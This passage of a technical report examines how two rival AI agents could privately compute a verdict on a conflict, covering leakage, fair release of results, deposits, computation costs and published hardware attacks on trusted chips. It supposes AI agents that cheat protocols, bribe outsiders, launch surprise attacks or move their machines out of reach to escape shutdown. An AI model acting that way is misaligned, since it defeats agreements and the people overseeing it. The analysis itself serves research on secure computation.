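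For example, let two parties have numbers from 0 to 9, and let the second ask whether the first number is less than or equal to its own. The first party doesn't want anyone to be more than 60% sure of its number. If the second party has a 0, a yes would reveal that the first also has a 0, so the protocol refuses. It also refuses if the second party has an 8, because a no would reveal a 9. If the first party saw this refusal, it would know that the second had a 0 or an 8. (The paper gives the second value as 9, but a party with a 9 would always hear yes and learn nothing.)

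Mardziel and colleagues assume that the parties are semi-honest, don't collude, and choose their questions independently of their secrets. Rivals might violate all three assumptions. A could enter a false strength that made the verdict more revealing, or choose a question because its spies had already ruled out some of the answers. B also has to estimate A's beliefs, and will let A learn too much if A already knows more than B thinks. The second method would be slow, since tracking beliefs takes far more work than computing the answer, and secure multiparty computation would multiply that work.

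Before A and B sign anything, they can still use the simpler method to test several possible verdicts and choose one that neither would refuse. They can do this without computing anything on their real secrets, so they give up little privacy.

### Leaks outside the verdict

Running time, memory access and message length can also reveal secrets. These leaks come from how the program runs, so an honest third party that released only the verdict would avoid them. They can easily give away more than the verdict does. In the earlier example of a simulation that runs longer when B is strong, the running time reveals 0.97 bits, even if the lottery reveals only 0.03.

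The remedy is a program that does the same work in the same order whatever the secrets are. A and B can write one as follows:

- **Fixed number of rounds.** The simulated war always lasts, say, 1,000 rounds. If one side collapses in round 200, the program continues with dummy calculations.
- **No secret branches.** When an attack might succeed or fail, the program calculates both outcomes. It then multiplies the one that happened by 1 and the other by 0, and adds them.
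- **No secret addresses.** To look up the defences at B's weak point, the program reads the entries for every location and keeps the right one in the same way. Someone who watches the memory sees it read them all.

Programs for secure multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption usually take roughly this form anyway, so this is extra work mainly if A and B use trusted hardware.

Padding the inputs to a fixed size hides their length, but A and B must then decide what the program does when a list is too long. If the program has room for 500 exploits and B has 600, it can drop 100 of them, which could make the verdict wrong, or report the overflow, which reveals to A that B has more than 500. *BlindStep* also has a fixed number of slots, and reports an overflow instead of silently dropping data. A and B could make an overflow unlikely by setting the limit far above what either expects to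 need. They would have to set it without looking at their own lists, since A would also learn something from B's request for more room.

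## Whether one side can take the verdict and withhold it from the other

A verdict that reveals little can still do harm if only one side receives it. When A and B run a simulation between themselves, they finish by exchanging the last pieces of the result, and one of them has to send first. If B sends first and A then disconnects, only A has the verdict. Homomorphic encryption with a joint key has the same weakness at the decryption step. With garbled circuits, one side reads the result first, and the other depends on it to pass the result on.

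Suppose the treaty that gives A its chance of winning plus 0.05 binds A and B only once both have the verdict. If A finishes the protocol, it gets 0.57 on average. If A stops as soon as it sees the verdict, it can demand the most that B would concede, and gets 0.62 on average.

A lottery for the whole stakes creates a stronger temptation to stop early. If A sees that it has lost the draw, it gets nothing by finishing, but if it stops, it can still ask for 0.5, which either kind of B would accept. It could also attack first or move its machines out of reach before B understands what has happened.

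### Cleve's theorem

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that A and B cannot solve the problem completely by releasing the verdict in many small steps to keep either from getting far ahead. He considered two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages for r rounds. If one quits, the other must still name a result. Whatever the protocol, one of them can bias the other's result by at least 1/(8r+2), provided that the two always agree when both follow it. With ten rounds, that minimum is about 1.2 percentage points.

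To see why, suppose each side keeps a note of the result it would announce if the other quit at that point. Before any messages are sent, the notes are independent, so they match half the time. At the end they always match. The chance of a match therefore rises by 1/2 over the protocol's 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more.

Suppose A sends that message. B's note will agree with A's more often after the message than before it. If A wants heads and its own note says heads, it sends the message and then quits. If its note says tails, it quits without sending. A could do the reverse to get tails. The biases from these two strategies add up to the rise in the chance of a match, so one of them must be at least 1/(8r). (Cleve's bound is slightly lower because it also covers protocols whose first notes are not evenly split.)

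A does this by following the protocol, looking at its own note and choosing when to stop. It does not have to break any encryption, so a stronger cipher would not help B.

The same argument applies to a weighted lottery. If A should win with probability 0.6, the notes match 52% of the time at the start, and one side can shift the probability by at least 0.12/r. With 100 rounds, this is about a tenth of a percentage point. A and B could tolerate that, but Cleve's result sets only a minimum, and a badly designed protocol can allow a much larger shift.

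The theorem also doesn't imply that a cheat can push the result in the direction it wants. A and B could agree that whoever quits loses the draw, so that quitting would only hurt the quitter. But they may not be able to tell who quit. If A jams the connection, each side's program detects only that the other has gone silent. Both conclude that they have won, so they still have no agreed result. An outside enforcer would face the same problem, because each side would accuse the other of quitting.

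### Hiding the round that counts

It is safer to use a protocol in which quitting hardly changes the odds. Early designs tossed many coins and took the majority, but one side could still bias the result by an amount of order 1/√r, so reducing the bias to 1% would take something like 10,000 rounds. More than twenty years after Cleve's theorem, Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, came within about a factor of two of his bound. A simplified version of their protocol works as follows:

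1. A and B use ordinary secure computation to choose a secret round between 1 and r, and to split a list of results into shares. Neither learns which round it is. If one of them quits at this stage, it has only random numbers.
2. In each round they swap shares, and each learns one result. Before the secret round, these are unrelated random draws. From the secret round onwards, both sides see the real result.
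3. If one side quits, the other keeps the last result it saw.

When A sees a loss, it can't tell whether that is the real result. If it quits too early, B keeps a random draw unrelated to what A saw, and if it quits too late, B already has the result. A gains only by quitting in exactly the right round, and its chance of doing so is at most 1/r. Even then, B's last draw is random, so A has only an even chance of changing the result.

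This limits the bias to 1/(2r). A can get close to the limit by quitting the first time it sees a loss, which raises its chance of winning a ten-round toss from 50% to 55%. The full protocol also randomly chooses which side learns the real result first, halving the bias again.

Moran and colleagues extended the method to weighted draws. For a lottery with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, their formula limits the bias to about 0.24/r, where r is the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds, A could gain less than 0.03% of the stakes. At 100 milliseconds each, those rounds would add less than two minutes. But the method covers only draws whose odds A and B already know, and in a conflict simulation the odds depend on B's secret strength.

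### When both sides can be sure of the verdict

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness, meaning that if a cheat gets the verdict, the honest side always gets it too. Cryptographers had generally assumed since Cleve's result that this was impossible. One of these functions is Yao's millionaires' problem, which for A and B is the question of who is stronger.

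Suppose again that strengths run from 1 to 10, and that A has 6 and B has either 4 or 9. As before, they split the results into shares and exchange them in rounds, but now each side learns the verdict in the round that matches its own strength. A learns it in round 6, a weak B in round 4 and a strong B in round 9. If A quits before B has the verdict, B computes it by assuming that A's strength equals the number of the round in which A quit.

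Against a strong B, A learns in round 6 that it is not the stronger side. If A quits at once, B assumes that A's strength is 6 and reaches the same verdict. If A waits until round 8, B assumes 8, which is still less than B's 9. A weak B gets the verdict first. A could quit in round 3 and leave B believing that A is no stronger than B, but then A would not have the verdict either. A could have caused the same mistake by entering a false strength of 3.

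The protocol needs as many rounds as there are possible strengths. At 100 milliseconds a round, a scale of 1 to 100 takes ten seconds, and a scale of 1 to 1,000,000 takes more than a day.

Gordon and colleagues proved that this method works for any yes-or-no question with a small number of possible inputs, unless it contains a pattern called an embedded XOR. A battle plan can easily create one. Suppose A can attack the north or the south, B is weak in one of them, and A wins only if it attacks there. If A and B could compute this verdict with complete fairness, they could each choose a place at random and the verdict would be a perfectly fair coin toss, which Cleve ruled out.

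Some larger functions that contain this pattern do have completely fair protocols. Asharov, Beimel and colleagues (2014), in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, later worked out which yes-or-no functions two parties can compute fairly. A and B can therefore compare their strengths with complete fairness, but a simulation that includes their plans may only allow a weaker guarantee.

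### Partial fairness

*Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2010) adapts the hidden round to verdicts, including forecasts and lotteries, that depend on secret inputs. Before the hidden round, each side sees decoy verdicts based on its own true strength and a random strength for the other. Even if A's spies have told it what verdict to expect, the decoys will sometimes match it, so A can't be sure when the real verdict has arrived.

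To keep the chance of unfairness below 1/p, the two agents need about p rounds for each possible strength of B. In the running example B has two possible strengths, so 200 rounds reduce the chance to 1%. If B's strength could be any whole number from 1 to 100, they need 10,000 rounds, or about 17 minutes.

A realistic simulation would have far too many possible inputs for this, because the inputs would include network maps and lists of exploits. Gordon and Katz also give a version whose length depends on the number of possible verdicts. If the verdict only names the winner, this version takes on the order of 20,000 rounds to limit the chance of unfairness to 1%. So a coarse verdict can help with fairness as well as leakage. If there are huge numbers of both inputs and verdicts, there may be no good solution, because Gordon and Katz found a function for which no protocol can push the chance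 of unfairness below one half.

Even when partial fairness works, B is left with a decoy verdict based on a random strength for A if A quits early. The definition of security allows this because A could have entered a random strength anyway. But suppose A is weak and sealed meters stop it from lying about its strength. If the treaty made B's last verdict binding, A could get around the meters by quitting in the first round.

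An older approach, gradual release, makes the verdict a little easier to decrypt in each round, so that both sides always need a similar amount of work to finish alone. *Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) avoids the usual impossibility result by letting the protocol depend on how long the cheating side's computers run. This suits A and B badly because one may have much faster hardware. Suppose A quits when a trillion keys remain. If B can test a billion a second and A has ten times the hardware, B needs up to 17 minutes and A needs less than two. Gordon and Katz add that the protocol doesn't tell the honest side when to start this search, so a cheat that can predict when it will start can quit at the best moment.

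### Rivals that want the verdict for themselves

All these protocols are meant to withstand a cheater who might do anything. Halpern and Teague, in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004), instead asked what self-interested parties would do if each wanted above all to learn the answer, and secondly wanted as few others as possible to learn it.

Halpern and Teague proved that if each party wants to learn the answer and would prefer that the others didn't, no protocol with a commonly known time limit works, unless the answer is always the same. In the last round, nobody gains by sending anything useful, because no reply can follow. Everyone can foresee this, so the same is true of the round before, and so on back to the start. The proof assumes that parties rule out any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then repeat this with the strategies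 that remain. Halpern and Teague note that their result for secret sharing doesn't hold under some other standard definitions of rational play, so it is less absolute than Cleve's.

Their way around it is to make the end unpredictable. Three players hold shares of the answer, and each tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α:

1. The players jointly compute whether the number of heads is odd, without showing their coins.
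2. A player sends its share if its own coin shows heads and the total is odd. So either all three send and everyone learns the answer, or at most one sends and nobody does.
3. If nobody has learned the answer and nobody has cheated, they start again with new shares. If someone has cheated, the others stop for good.

A player that is supposed to send its share doesn't know whether the other two will also send theirs. If they do, it can hold back its share and be the only one to learn the answer. If they don't, they notice the missing share and the game ends. With a small enough α, the second case is much more likely, so the player does better to send its share.

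The protocol needs a smaller α when A gains more from learning the verdict alone or loses less from a failed run. Suppose learning the verdict alone is worth an extra 0.2 of the stakes to A, and A loses 0.1 if the run fails. An α of 0.4 is then enough, and the protocol takes 78 rounds on average. If learning it alone is worth 0.5 and A loses only 0.01 from a failed run, α has to be about 0.12, and the average rises to 2,900 rounds. If A loses nothing from a failed run, no α works. The designer therefore needs to know roughly what each player wants, and rivals have reasons to hide this.

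A and B would also need a third player. Halpern and Teague proved that two players who each hold half of a secret can't solve the problem under the same standard of rationality, even without a time limit.

Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, were more optimistic about two parties, but their standard was weaker, requiring only that neither side could gain by deviating while the other followed the protocol. They showed that a suitable protocol exists whenever both sides would strictly prefer to use an honest third party that always gives the verdict to both. Their protocol also hides which round delivers the real verdict, and its decoys are the guesses each side would make if the other refused to take part.

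In one example, two parties want to know whether their random bits differ. A party scores 1 if only it is right, −1 if only the other is right, and 0 otherwise. Each party scores 0 if they compute the answer together and averages 0 by guessing, so neither has a reason to take part. If each instead scores 0.5 when both are right, guessing averages only 0.125, and both will finish the protocol.

By this test, B has no reason to compute a forecast, since it can already work out the answer and would rather let A guess. B takes part only because the treaty gives it 0.05 more than fighting. Rivals will therefore finish the computation more reliably if the verdict comes with a settlement both want than if it only gives them information.

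### Deposits

A and B could also make quitting expensive. Before the run, each hands a deposit to an outsider or a smart contract, and loses it if its messages don't arrive by a deadline. The deposit has to be larger than what a side could gain by stopping. For the treaty above and the two lotteries from the previous section, these are the figures for A:

| Verdict | What A gets by finishing | What A could get by stopping | Deposit must exceed |
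|---|---|---|---|
| Exact odds plus 0.05 | 0.65 or 0.45 | 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Draw between shares of 0.7 and 0.3, A loses | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Draw for the whole stakes, A loses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If stopping also lets A launch a surprise attack, the deposit has to cover the value of that too.

These figures assume that A survives if it loses. Suppose instead that A is shut down if it loses either the draw or a war. It then cares about the deposit only if it fights and wins, in which case it has the whole stakes minus the 0.1 it lost in the war. A deposit of less than 0.9 still leaves it something to gain by fighting, however unlikely it is to win. To deter such an agent, a deposit has to be worth almost as much as everything in dispute. It is cheaper to choose a verdict that always leaves the loser with more than it expects from a war.

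The penalty for missing a deadline can also fall on the wrong side, if A jams B's connection and B's last message arrives late. B could send the message by several routes, or the two sides could agree on a long deadline. But if B has already sent its share of the verdict, a long deadline gives A more time to act on the verdict while only A knows it.

### Releasing the verdict to both sides at once

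Outside parties can prevent this without punishing A if a majority of them are honest. They can finish the run after A disconnects, so this works even if A has little left to lose. However, Cleve proved that the problem returns if half the participants work together, so A may try to bribe the outsiders to show it the verdict first.

A has to pay the bribe before it knows whether it will need it. In the draw for the whole stakes, A loses 48% of the time, and being able to stop is then worth 0.5 of the stakes, so A would pay up to 0.24. With three outsiders it has to bribe two, so it can offer each up to 0.12. A large enough penalty could deter them from accepting. Stephenson and colleagues made a similar calculation for hardware providers. The outsiders still care about a fine because, unlike A, they don't expect to be destroyed, but a fine doesn't help if A hacks them.

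Trusted hardware can release the verdict to both sides at once only if both messages get through. If A controls the network, it can keep its own copy and block B's. Making the chip wait for a receipt from B doesn't solve this, because A can block the receipt or whatever the chip sends after it.

A and B could do better with a chip on each side. The chips would run a protocol with a hidden round and show their owners nothing until the protocol ended. A could still cut the connection, but it couldn't look at a note first, as Cleve's cheat does. It would have to cut at random, with at most a 1 in r chance that only its own chip would have the verdict. Before the end A wouldn't know whether it was winning, so cutting the connection would usually achieve no more than refusing to take part. But A's chip would be in A's own building, and if A could read the chip's memory, it could again choose the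 best moment to quit.

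## How large a simulation can be computed in private

The formula a/(a+b) takes one addition and one division, so any of the three technologies can compute it quickly. It is also a crude forecast of a war. A and B would have more reason to believe a forecast from a program that simulated the fight step by step, with many machines and many decisions on each side. Such a program might take longer to run in private than either is willing to wait.

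### A small simulated war

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which each force shrinks in proportion to the size of the other. Suppose each unit of strength destroys 0.001 enemy units per step, and A starts with 60 units against a weak B with 40. After one step, A has 60 − 0.001 × 40 = 59.96 and B has 40 − 0.001 × 60 = 39.94. B reaches zero at step 805, when A still has about 45. If B is strong and starts with 90, A reaches zero at step 805 and B has about 67 left.

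If both sides know that the rate is 0.001, this takes very little computation or communication with secret sharing, because each side can multiply its shares by a public number without sending a message. But how fast A destroys B's machines depends on A's exploits and B's defences, so the two rates are secret too. Each step then needs two multiplications of one secret by another, so 1,000 steps need 2,000.

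With fixed rates, the same side always wins. To get a probability, the program has to simulate the battle many times, each time drawing the rates at random from a range that reflects their uncertainty. After 10,000 runs, the computed chance of winning is typically within half a percentage point of the model's exact value. Those runs take 20 million secret multiplications. Without encryption, an ordinary processor core could do them in about 0.02 seconds, at about a billion multiplications a second.

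A more realistic program needs many more, because it has to do the same work whatever the secrets are. A battle between forces of 60 and 40 takes 805 steps, but one between forces of 60 and 58 would take about 2,040. If A and B want the program to settle close fights, it has to run every one-sided fight for just as long.

Choices add more work. If B can respond to each attack in one of ten ways, an encrypted program has to calculate all ten. Over five stages that makes 50 calculations, which is tolerable. Finding B's best sequence of responses is much harder, because there are 100,000 possible sequences. A chess program saves time by dropping a line of play once it looks bad, but an encrypted program that did this would reveal which lines looked bad.

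Looking up data often takes even more computation. Suppose an attack spreads through a network of 10,000 machines, and at each step the program has to look up how well one of them is defended. The simplest way to hide which one is to read the whole list, which takes one multiplication per entry. One run of 1,000 steps then takes 10 million multiplications, and 10,000 runs take 100 billion. A technique called oblivious RAM keeps reshuffling the data so the program can read fewer entries, but the reshuffling takes so much computation that the technique saves work mainly on long lists.

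Decimal numbers also cause trouble. Computers usually store them in floating point, where the position of the point varies. To add two such numbers, a program has to line up the points, which under encryption means doing so without knowing where they are. In *The Final Security Frontier*, Brandon, Stillman and colleagues tested secure multiparty computation for satellites using fixed-point numbers instead. One of their programs kept 33 binary digits before the point and 30 after it. That gives a precision of about a billionth, which would be ample for the small war above. But the parties have to trim the surplus digits after every multiplication, an extra step that the count of 20 million leaves out.

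### How long 20 million multiplications take

The 2011 version of SPDZ, the protocol that catches false shares, gives a cautious estimate for rivals who trust nobody else. It took 13 milliseconds per multiplication with three parties, so 20 million multiplications would take three days. A and B are only two parties and would probably need less time, especially with a newer protocol. They could also divide the work among machines, because the 10,000 runs don't depend on one another. With 100 machines on each side and a fast enough network, three days would become about 45 minutes.

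Varkel's bachelor's thesis, *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (2026), gives a rough speed for outside parties that hold the shares. Varkel measured how long three servers took to estimate a satellite's position and velocity from six known points on its path. The servers needed 15.55 milliseconds for about 66 multiplications and 30 divisions, or roughly 6,000 operations a second. At that rate, 20 million multiplications would take 54 minutes. The actual time could be much shorter, because divisions are slower than multiplications and the servers could process many runs in parallel. However, the servers were semi-honest. In one of Brandon and colleagues' tests, protecting against one malicious party among three made the calculation about ten times slower, which would turn 54 minutes into nine hours.

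These estimates apply the two speeds to the small war, with and without the list of 10,000 machines:

| Simulation | Secret multiplications | Three semi-honest servers | SPDZ in 2011 | Ordinary processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One battle | 2,000 | 0.3 seconds | 26 seconds | Instant |
| 10,000 battles | 20 million | 54 minutes | 3 days | 0.02 seconds |
| One battle with the list | 10 million | 27 minutes | 1.5 days | 0.01 seconds |
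| 10,000 battles with the list | 100 billion | 6 months | 41 years | 100 seconds |

These figures leave out the time spent waiting for messages. With a 50-millisecond wait at each step, a battle of 1,000 steps takes 50 seconds. More machines would not shorten this wait, but A and B could run all 10,000 battles at once and still wait 50 seconds in total.

Garbled circuits avoid the waiting but are poorly suited to this model. If one multiplication takes 4,000 gates, 20 million multiplications would take 36 days at the speed of ExTRUST, the design for comparing secret exploits.

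Homomorphic encryption has a different advantage because CKKS works on thousands of numbers at once. If all 10,000 battles fit into one ciphertext, 20 million multiplications become 2,000. If each of these takes one second, including its share of the time spent refreshing the noise, the whole simulation takes about half an hour. With the list of machines, it would take nearly four months.

A and B can avoid most of this work if they want a lottery rather than a forecast. As in Clifton's example, a single battle with secret random rates gives each side the right chance of winning, so they don't need the other 9,999 runs. This verdict reveals the least about B's strength and takes the least computation. Even the 2011 protocol could prepare it in under half a minute.

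### Satellites that might collide

The closest thing to a private conflict simulation that researchers have built and timed is a forecast of whether two satellites will collide. In 2009 a disused Russian satellite hit a working American one, and the crash left more than 1,800 pieces of debris over 10 centimetres across. Operators could avoid such accidents by pooling data on where their satellites are heading. But they often regard that data as a trade secret, and an enemy could use it to aim an anti-satellite weapon.

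*Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to calculate the probability that two satellites will collide. Each operator supplies its satellite's position, velocity and radius, and the uncertainty in its position. The program adds the two uncertainties and projects the result onto a plane at right angles to the satellites' relative motion. It then calculates the probability that the satellites will pass within a distance equal to the sum of their radii. This requires a double integral, which is difficult to compute accurately under encryption.

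*High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes how two operators can privately compute the probability that their satellites will collide, with no outside help. The protocol combines secret sharing with garbled circuits, and one forecast took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The researchers proved it secure against semi-honest operators and showed how to add authentication codes to stop an operator from cheating.

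An earlier project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA used floating-point arithmetic on secret data, according to Cybernetica's *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories*. Cybernetica, the Estonian company behind the software, is now developing ShareSat, a system Varkel worked on with the European Space Agency. ShareSat finds the moment when two satellites are closest by narrowing it down to a short interval and then checking about 100 moments within it. At 15.55 milliseconds per estimate, these checks would take about three seconds for both satellites.

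Varkel's results also show how much accuracy can cost. The agency's target was an error of no more than a metre:

| Known points used | Time per estimate | Average error in position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 ms | 15 km |
| 4 | 6.79 ms | 22 m |
| 6 | 15.55 ms | 3 cm |

A forecast of war doesn't need this kind of precision, because nobody knows the rates of destruction to three decimal places. A and B could use cruder arithmetic than the satellite operators and use the time saved to run a more detailed model.

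Homomorphic encryption can only add and multiply, which makes the integral awkward to compute, so Suh and colleagues replaced it with repeated random trials, like the 10,000 battles. Their program draws possible positions for the satellites and counts how many lead to a collision. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. In the small war, running 100 battles would take a hundredth of the computation and give an error of about five percentage points. Their design uses two operators and a cloud server, and assumes that all three are semi-honest.

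Brandon and colleagues come closest to the conditions that A and B would face, because they also tested malicious parties. They used small computer boards of a type that can survive in orbit, connected at 10 megabits a second. In the first task, one satellite works out how to steer around another. In the second, three satellites combine their measurements of an object they are inspecting. These were the fastest results for each set of assumptions:

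| Task | Who may cheat | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, two satellites | Nobody (semi-honest) | 7.38 seconds |
| Steering, two satellites | Either satellite | 16 minutes |
| Inspection, three satellites | Nobody (semi-honest, honest majority) | 0.28 seconds |
| Inspection, three satellites | One of the three | 2.7 seconds |
| Inspection, three satellites | Any two of the three | 47 minutes |

The steering program needs only about seven multiplications of one secret by another, a few divisions, one comparison and one exponential, which was the slowest step. It also adds a little random noise to the result, because the satellite that receives it could otherwise work out the other satellite's secret data. Even with so little arithmetic, the program took sixteen minutes, which is too long for satellites that need an answer within five.

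A and B would be faster than the satellites. In the 16-minute run, each satellite had to send about 700 megabytes, which took around 60% of the time because the link was so slow. Most of the 47 minutes also went on preparation that doesn't depend on the secrets, and once that was complete, the satellites needed only 1.25 seconds. A and B could do this preparation in advance, which satellites can't do for an emergency they don't expect.

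Brandon and colleagues also saved work by leaving the satellites' positions unencrypted, since anyone with a good telescope can find them. Earlier designs had hidden everything. In the running example, B already knows that A's strength is 60, so A and B could treat it as public, and multiplying a secret number by it would take almost no work.

Simulating a war is a much larger problem than forecasting a satellite collision. The standard collision forecast uses 13 numbers from each operator, assumes that the satellites move in straight lines during the encounter, and involves no decisions. A war between AI agents could involve thousands of machines on each side, and what each machine does next could depend on what has just happened to the others. The satellite projects show that rivals can compute a difficult formula in private, but they provide little evidence about whether rivals could privately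 run a program with many choices and lookups.

### An epidemic in Oxford

*Private Agent-Based Modeling* (Chopra, Quera-Bofarull and colleagues, 2024) simulates an epidemic among more than 150,000 people in Oxford over 60 days. Each simulated person is susceptible, infected or recovered, and can catch the disease from people at home, work or school. The simulation requires at least 9 million updates, and the program never collects anyone's health data in one place.

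It can do this because almost none of the work happens under encryption. Each day, every person's device receives the number of that person's contacts who are infected. The contacts' devices compute this number by secret sharing, so the person's device sees only the total. It then computes locally, without encryption, whether its owner catches the disease. The program never multiplies one secret by another, so the private part takes very little computation.

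In the model, the disease hardly spread once about 75% of people wore masks. A policymaker would see the infection curve without learning who was infected or who wore a mask.

A and B could not divide up the simulation of a war in this way. If B itself calculated whether A's attack had disabled each of B's machines, it would see which ones had failed, and could work out what A's exploit does and how to repair the flaw. The condition of every machine has to stay secret from its owner until the program ends, so most of the updates have to happen under encryption.

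Even in the epidemic model, the running totals can reveal private information, because a participant with only one contact can tell from the total whether that person is infected. The design also assumes that everyone follows the protocol, which is more reasonable for people in a health study than for two agents on the verge of war.

### Simulations that run on large neural networks

In a more ambitious simulation, AI models could make each side's decisions, as human commanders do in a war game. Neural networks suit encryption better than ordinary war models in one respect, which is that they mostly do additions and multiplications in a fixed order and so have few branches to hide. But they need billions of multiplications, and they also use exponentials and similar functions, which are slow to compute on secret data.

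Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. The input determines which ones, so an encrypted version has to either run all of them or reveal which ones it used. If a model normally uses a twentieth of its parameters, running all of them in private could take up to 20 times as much computation, before counting what encryption adds.

Forough and colleagues say that MPC and homomorphic encryption both make computation 100 to 10,000 times slower, and consider them impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. The slowdowns in tests of TRUCE, the platform for running secret models on secret questions, fall within this range.

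To see what this means for a conflict simulation, suppose that a simulated war involves 200 decisions and that each takes as long as one question in those tests. The range for homomorphic encryption is Forough and colleagues' slowdown applied to the speed of Llama 2 on ordinary hardware:

| Method | Model | Protects against | Slowdown | One simulated war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, two parties | BERT-Base | Semi-honest parties | 965 times | 4.4 minutes |
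| MPC, two parties | Llama 2 7B | Semi-honest parties | 232 times | 41 minutes |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama 2 7B | A machine that reads the data | 100 to 10,000 times | 18 minutes to 29 hours |
| Confidential Nvidia H100 | Llama 2 7B | The machine's operator | 1.01 times | 11 seconds |
| Confidential Nvidia B200 | Up to 229 billion parameters | The machine's operator | 1.01 to 1.03 times | Not tested |

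The MPC times assume semi-honest parties, so they are too low for A and B. When Brandon and colleagues switched from a semi-honest protocol to a closely related malicious one, the steering task took 20 to 45 times as long. If the same slowdown applied to Llama 2, one simulated war would take between 14 and 31 hours. These are also quick decisions, whereas a model that reasons in writing has to run again for every word or part of a word. If each run took as long as a test question, 500 runs would take 1.7 hours even with semi-honest parties.

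Faster processors alone might not help much, because even over the fast connection in the TRUCE tests, sending Llama 2's messages would take roughly as long as the whole calculation did. Homomorphic encryption sends little data, so a chip built for it would be less limited by the connection, but it would have to run 100 to 10,000 times faster than current software to match ordinary computing.

The companies in those tests wanted to keep their models secret, but A and B can run a conflict simulation on a model they both already have. Most of the multiplications would then combine a secret number with a public one, and under secret sharing A and B could do these without exchanging messages. They would still need the protocol to compute exponentials and to multiply parts of the secret input by one another.

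For now, only trusted hardware can run a simulation that uses large models for hundreds of decisions, and run it often enough to estimate a probability. At 11 seconds per war, 100 runs on one H100 would take 18 minutes. Forough and colleagues still list the speed of confidential GPUs on large models as an open problem, despite the good results on the B200. Hiding which parts of memory the program uses would slow it down. But an ordinary processor core would take under two minutes to do even the 100 billion multiplications for 10,000 battles with the full list of machines.

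### Doing most of the work before encrypting

A and B can often shrink the private part of the calculation. With fixed rates, the small war doesn't need 1,000 steps, because Lanchester's equations imply that a side wins if its rate of destruction times the square of its strength is larger than the other side's. With equal rates, A's strength of 60 gives 3,600, compared with 1,600 for a weak B with 40 and 8,100 for a strong B with 90. If each side's rate depends only on its own weapons, each can calculate its number alone, and they only need to compare the two numbers privately, as in Yao's millionaires' problem. If the rates depend on secrets from both sides, calculating them takes a few more private steps. The shortcut stops working if either side can retreat or bring in reinforcements, because the equations then change partway through.

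For a complicated war with only a few secrets, A and B could prepare a table of outcomes in advance. Suppose the only secrets are their two strengths, each a whole number from 1 to 100. A and B can run the full simulation in the open for all 10,000 possible pairs, even using large neural networks. If each run took a minute, one machine would need about a week. A then takes the 100 verdicts for its own strength of 60, and B uses oblivious transfer to read only the verdict for its own strength, without showing A which one it read.

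This reduces even a very large simulation to a single lookup, though if the rivals might be malicious, the protocol would also need to check that A offered the right 100 verdicts. But the table grows quickly with the number of secret facts. If each side had ten, with ten possible values each, the table would need 10²⁰ entries.

If A and B had more secrets, they could train a small neural network to imitate the large simulation. They would run the large simulation in the open on many invented wars, then train the network to predict the results. A network with 100 inputs and two layers of 100 units needs about 20,000 multiplications, a thousandth of the number for 10,000 battles. Because A and B would train it in the open, its parameters would be public, and the private computation would mainly be one step for each of the 200 units. The network is also small enough for the proofs of correct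 computation that work with homomorphic encryption. But it would be reliable only for wars like the invented ones. If B's strength came from a kind of weapon that A had never thought of, the examples probably wouldn't include it.

A and B could also combine trusted hardware with MPC. A confidential GPU could simulate the parts of the war that depend on network maps and numbers of machines, and return the results as secret shares that neither side could read alone. A and B would then use MPC to combine these results with their exploits. Anyone who broke into the chip would get the maps but not the exploits, which would never enter it. If the simulation produced a chance of success for each of 1,000 kinds of attack, picking out the one that matched A's exploit would take only about 1,000 multiplications in MPC.

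Most of these savings come from letting each side process its own secrets before entering them, which makes false inputs harder to detect. A sealed meter can sign the number of machines in B's data centres, but not B's estimate of how well those machines would resist an attack, because B produced that estimate with its own software. B would have to prove that it had calculated the estimate correctly from the signed figures. This is easy for a short formula, but if B had run a long simulation, the proof could take more computation than A and B had saved.

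## Whether the chips and the ciphers withstand a capable rival

Of the three methods, only trusted hardware can run a large simulation at a practical speed, but since 2025 researchers have broken the main versions that A and B could buy or rent. Some of the attacks need equipment that costs less than a laptop. Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption depend on mathematics instead, and AI systems have begun to find flaws that human experts had missed in ciphers.

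### Attacks that need access to the machine

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory: Battering RAM, WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says its board costs less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) lists the products Battering RAM affects.

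| Attack | Products | Memory | Cost of the device | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 | Power to read and change memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 (older) | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

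An attacker doesn't need the machine for long. The WireTap team extracted a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three attacks for A and B because it works on recent servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign any report they liked. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU programs without protection while still passing the checks. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack would cost around $170,000.

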